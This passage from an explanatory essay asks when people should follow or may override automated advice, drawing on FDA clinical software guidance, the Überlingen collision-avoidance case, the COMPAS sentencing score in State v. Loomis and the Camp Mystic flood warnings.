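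Software for urgent decisions can't be exempt from regulation, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and expects automation bias to get worse under time pressure. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours or warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can't.

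The January 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA now doesn't intend to regulate software that recommends a single option if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In at least one place, the text published on 6 January still treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third condition, which The National Law Review thought might be an oversight. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a small correction about urgency. Urgency still counts against software under the fourth condition.

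If software fails the test, FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective, often before it goes on sale. Failing does not ban the software or oblige a doctor to follow it. In effect, a regulator checks the software when the clinician can't, but no regulator has to approve a go/no-go app before a private pilot buys it.

Like EASA's levels, the test covers only the software's design, so a program still passes if a doctor with 40 patients to see accepts every recommendation without reading it.

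It also doesn't settle who pays when a recommendation harms someone. American courts generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent professional would have, so neither following the program nor overruling it is a complete defence. The hospital may be liable as the clinician's employer or for installing the software carelessly. The maker may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning, though some courts have doubted that software is a "product". Makers can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Since the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, federal law has blocked many claims over devices that passed FDA's most demanding review, but most software reaches the market by an easier route and generally doesn't get that protection.

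The better the software's explanations, the more easily its maker can argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake. Yet an experiment suggests that ignoring the software is not the safest choice for doctors, even if it may feel that way. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the software had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient toward doctors who followed it than toward those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave doctors no similar protection.

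### Why pilots must follow a collision warning

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. It first alerts the pilots to an aircraft that may come too close. If the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or limit a climb or descent, usually less than 40 seconds before the closest approach.

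When both aircraft have the system, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. A crew that ignores its advisory and stays level still leaves the other some room to escape, but a crew that does the opposite of its advisory takes that room away.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a cargo Boeing 757 flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. They were the only aircraft in that sector's upper airspace, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested, and he was using a second screen to guide a late arrival into another airport.

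The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. According to Learmount in FlightGlobal, the crew began descending within seven seconds, and then their system issued an advisory to climb. They kept descending. Seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction, which may have confirmed their decision. The Boeing's crew had immediately obeyed their own advisory to descend. The Tupolev's system called for a steeper climb 28 seconds after its first advisory, but its crew ignored that too. The aircraft collided about eight seconds later. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records that everyone aboard died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the two pilots of the Boeing.

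Either source of advice would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan depended on the Boeing staying level, and the system's depended on the Tupolev climbing. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knew that the Boeing had an advisory to descend. Even an experienced captain could not have worked this out from the cockpit in the time available, which is the main reason for making the advisory binding.

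The rules at the time did not make the collision-avoidance system's advisory clearly binding. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, considers it unfair to blame only the Russian pilots, because American rules gave the system priority over the controller but ICAO's did not cover conflicts between the two. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, German investigators called ICAO's rules ambiguous and found that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. But the investigators, as quoted by FlightGlobal, thought the system's design left crews no procedure except to follow an advisory, even against a controller's instruction.

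There had also been a warning. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost the same way.

In November 2003 ICAO clarified that a pilot who receives a resolution advisory must follow it immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot still makes the final decision, but can reject the advisory only because of dangers that the system can't detect.

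Pilots can't check the system's logic in flight, so engineers and regulators have to check it beforehand. They also have to plan for pilots who don't follow its advisories. A later version of the software, for example, is better at detecting that one aircraft is moving the wrong way and reversing the other's advisory.

The problem persisted despite a clear rule. In June 2011 a Germanwings airliner and another aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. One crew followed its advisory at first, then went back to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. Pilots routinely obey controllers and may never see a real advisory, so operators have to train them to follow the advisory instead when one occurs.

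The investigators directed their broadest criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, and the failures went well beyond what the controller did that night. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and both children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

### A risk score that a judge may not rely on

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he denied it. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten, based mostly on criminal history. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk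 assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because Northpointe, the program's maker, kept the formula secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge may consider it when deciding whether a defendant can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

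Every report containing a score must also warn the judge in writing that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not a particular person, and that some studies suggest the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The report must disclose that nobody had tested the program on Wisconsin's population and that its designers had not intended it for sentencing.

The ruling makes it hard to say what the score is for, because if other reasons must be enough to support the sentence, the score shouldn't change it. The court accepted that the trial judge had given Loomis's score little or no weight, because the judge said he would have passed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are bad at telling what influenced them. A judge swayed by a score can nearly always find other reasons for the sentence in a long criminal record.

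Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, such as the number of times the police had arrested him, but not how the program weighted them. The warnings give a judge reason to be careful but don't include this information either. Medical software with undisclosed weights would probably fail FDA's review test, and a regulator could then examine it. Loomis's judge had no explanation of the weights, and there was no equivalent regulator to examine the program.

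Studies of other courts suggest that judges do respond to risk scores, though not consistently. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines the use of these scores in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, even though the young are more likely to reoffend, and appeared to use the scores less over time.

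That leniency may come from misjudging risk, or from believing that a 19-year-old deserves another chance. We can't tell which is right from the score, because a sentence is also supposed to reflect blame. The need to weigh blame is a good reason to leave the decision with a judge, but it has little to do with how well the judge predicts risk.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined judges who overrode an algorithm's advice about releasing defendants before trial. Judged on prediction alone, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. Bail decisions are narrower than sentencing decisions, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it does suggest that people with the right to override advice don't necessarily know when to use it. Wisconsin's corrections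 department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. Tracking that rate is sensible, provided somebody also checks whether the disagreements were right.

Judges answer for a bad sentence mainly through appeals, since the law protects them from suits for damages. In State v. Loomis, Northpointe, the company that developed the risk-assessment software used at sentencing, was not a party to the case, and Loomis, the defendant, bore the consequences of any error.

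### Flood warnings in Texas

In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters warn people about floods but don't order them to leave. In Texas, local officials have that power. The county judge, who despite the title is the county's elected head, directs emergency management outside the cities. State emergency managers can advise, send equipment and hold briefings, but local officials don't have to attend the briefings, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

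The case for this division resembles the case for letting a ship's master decide. A forecaster two counties away doesn't know which roads flood first or which campsites are full. Local officials should know, and voters can remove them from office. But the division works only if someone local is awake to make the decision.

Most of the warning times below come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). The account of events at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River, comes from the legislative committees.

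| Time | What forecasters did or observed | What happened locally |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Issued a flood watch, meaning that flooding was possible | County officials made no effective preparations with the camps |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Issued a flash flood warning, which also went to mobile phones | The camp's co-director, Dick Eastland, was awake and monitoring the weather |
| About 1:45 a.m. | Warning still in force | Eastland woke his son to help secure boats and equipment |
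| About 2:30 a.m. | Warning still in force | Teenage counselors reported water in two cabins; Eastland sent them back |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reached flood stage at Hunt, downstream of the camp | Eastland began moving campers by vehicle |
| 3:38 to 3:43 a.m. | Telephoned the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office | Nobody answered |
| 4:03 a.m. | Declared a flash flood emergency, the most serious alert | The flood was already under way at the camp |
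| 5:10 a.m. | Last reading at Hunt, 37.52 feet | |
| 6:19 a.m. | Reached the emergency coordinator | |

The flood killed at least 135 people in Texas, including 25 campers, two counselors and Eastland himself at Camp Mystic.

Some officials blamed the forecast. Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, said that earlier forecasts of up to 6 inches of rain "did not predict the amount of rain that we saw", according to The Texas Tribune's *In Texas region prone to catastrophic floods, questions grow* (2025). About 10 to 15 inches fell on the upper river. That helps explain why nobody evacuated the camps on the evening of the 3rd, but it does little to explain what happened after 1:14 the next morning. The warning issued then named Hunt and mentioned life-threatening flooding. It came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage there, compared with the Weather Service's goal of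 65. Kerrville, further downstream, got only 26 minutes from the warning that covered it. The inspector general reported these lead times without judging whether they were sufficient.

Under Kerr County's emergency plan, a flash flood warning was a reason for "High Readiness", which "may include" evacuating low-lying areas. The county judge was away and unaware of the flood, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with nobody standing in for him. The plan had a line of succession, but that only helps if the next person knows they are in charge. The legislative committees concluded that county officials had "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts.

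Forecasters normally advise officials, but that night they also needed information from the county. There was no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the fork where the camp stood, so they wanted someone local to describe the river conditions. When nobody answered, they declared the emergency from radar and rain gauges. Local knowledge is supposed to justify leaving the decision to officials, but the forecasters could not get that knowledge from the county.

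Camp Mystic could have moved its campers without an official order. Under its written plan, they were to shelter in their cabins and await instructions. If there was a water level at which they should leave, only Eastland knew it. Nobody used the camp's loudspeaker system, and at least 39 adults besides the cabin counselors had no assigned role. The committees found that everyone could have walked the very short distance to higher ground at 3:00 a.m. or earlier.

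A fixed rule to walk uphill at every flash flood warning would rarely have disrupted the camp, because only two such warnings covered it during camp season between October 2007 and July 2025. Before October 2007, forecasters issued these warnings for whole counties, and the committees count 21 summer days with warnings between 2002 and 2007, or three or four a year. Staff would probably have tired of moving hundreds of children that often. More precise warnings made a binding rule practical, but the camp did not adopt one.

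A late evacuation can be deadlier than none. In 1987 another camp in the area put its campers on a bus as the river rose. The water caught them, and ten drowned.

Texas has since required camps to train staff on a written emergency plan, submit the plan for state approval every year, monitor weather alerts and install a warning system. It also bars most cabins from floodplains. Counselors could not reach the camp's owners during the flood, and lawmakers have promised to address that remaining gap in the session that begins in January 2027, according to KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026). Local officials still hold the power to order an evacuation.

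The committees left legal responsibility to the civil cases. The families would probably find it hard to recover damages from the forecasters, for the same reason that the fishermen's families lost their case after the Georges Bank storm.

### Does the pattern hold?

| Field | Who has the last word? | May they ignore the advice? | How much time? | Can they check the reasoning? | Who answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
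| Clinical software | Clinician | Yes | Often hours or days, sometimes minutes | Yes, if the software passes FDA's test | Clinician, hospital and sometimes the maker |
| Collision avoidance | Pilot | Only if following it would endanger the aircraft | Seconds | Not in flight | Crew, airline and air traffic service |
| Sentencing scores | Judge | Yes | Usually days or weeks | The inputs but not the formula | Judge, through appeals |
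| Flood evacuation | Local officials, or whoever runs the site | Yes, unless their own plan forbids it | Hours, then minutes | Partly, by looking at the river | Officials to voters, site operators in court |

Collision avoidance and most medicine fit the pattern well. A doctor choosing a treatment for kidney disease has time to think, has information about the patient that the software lacks, and doesn't need another doctor to make the opposite choice at the same moment.

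Camp Mystic does not fit, because the decision had to be made quickly and also depended on local knowledge, such as which cabins flooded first and where the high ground was. Instead of relying on a man with a walkie-talkie at three in the morning, the camp could have put that knowledge into a plan in the spring, when there was time to walk the routes, and followed the plan once the weather warning came. Local knowledge is a reason to have local people write the rule, but it only sometimes justifies letting them improvise.

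Sepsis alarms are also fast, but it would be a mistake to make doctors obey them all, because speed makes advice harder to check without making it better. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis program at a Michigan hospital system. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition. If doctors had given strong antibiotics after every alarm, roughly seven in eight of the flagged patients would have received them for a condition they didn't have. The maker has since revised the program.

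Some slow decisions also need binding advice. Launch teams at Cape Canaveral may have hours to discuss a cloud, but they are still not allowed to overrule the lightning rules. A large coastal city may have two or three days to prepare for a hurricane, but if everyone chooses when to leave, the people in most danger can get stuck behind people who could have stayed home. Officials therefore order evacuations by zone to coordinate departures, a need that depends little on how much time is available.

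Sentencing is slow and leaves the judge free to disagree, as the pattern recommends, but the usual reason for discretion, that judges can improve on the algorithm's predictions, is weak. Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm made worse predictions than it did. Judges should keep the decision because someone has to weigh punishment against mercy and give the defendant reasons, even if the software predicts perfectly.

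So time and local knowledge are only a rough guide. It is usually more informative to compare the harm from obeying bad advice with the harm from ignoring good advice, as the cost-loss rule does, and to ask whether anyone else's safety depends on a predictable response. An unnecessary climb does an airliner little harm, while ignoring a correct advisory can kill everyone aboard two aircraft. Similarly, campers who walk uphill unnecessarily lose some sleep.

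By the same comparison, a rule could require an easy first step without dictating the more consequential one. It could require a nurse to examine a patient within minutes of a sepsis alarm but leave the decision about antibiotics to the doctor. It could require a county to wake its emergency coordinator for a flash flood warning but leave the evacuation order to officials. Many false alarms would be acceptable in either case, because responding to one would take only a few minutes or interrupt a night's sleep.
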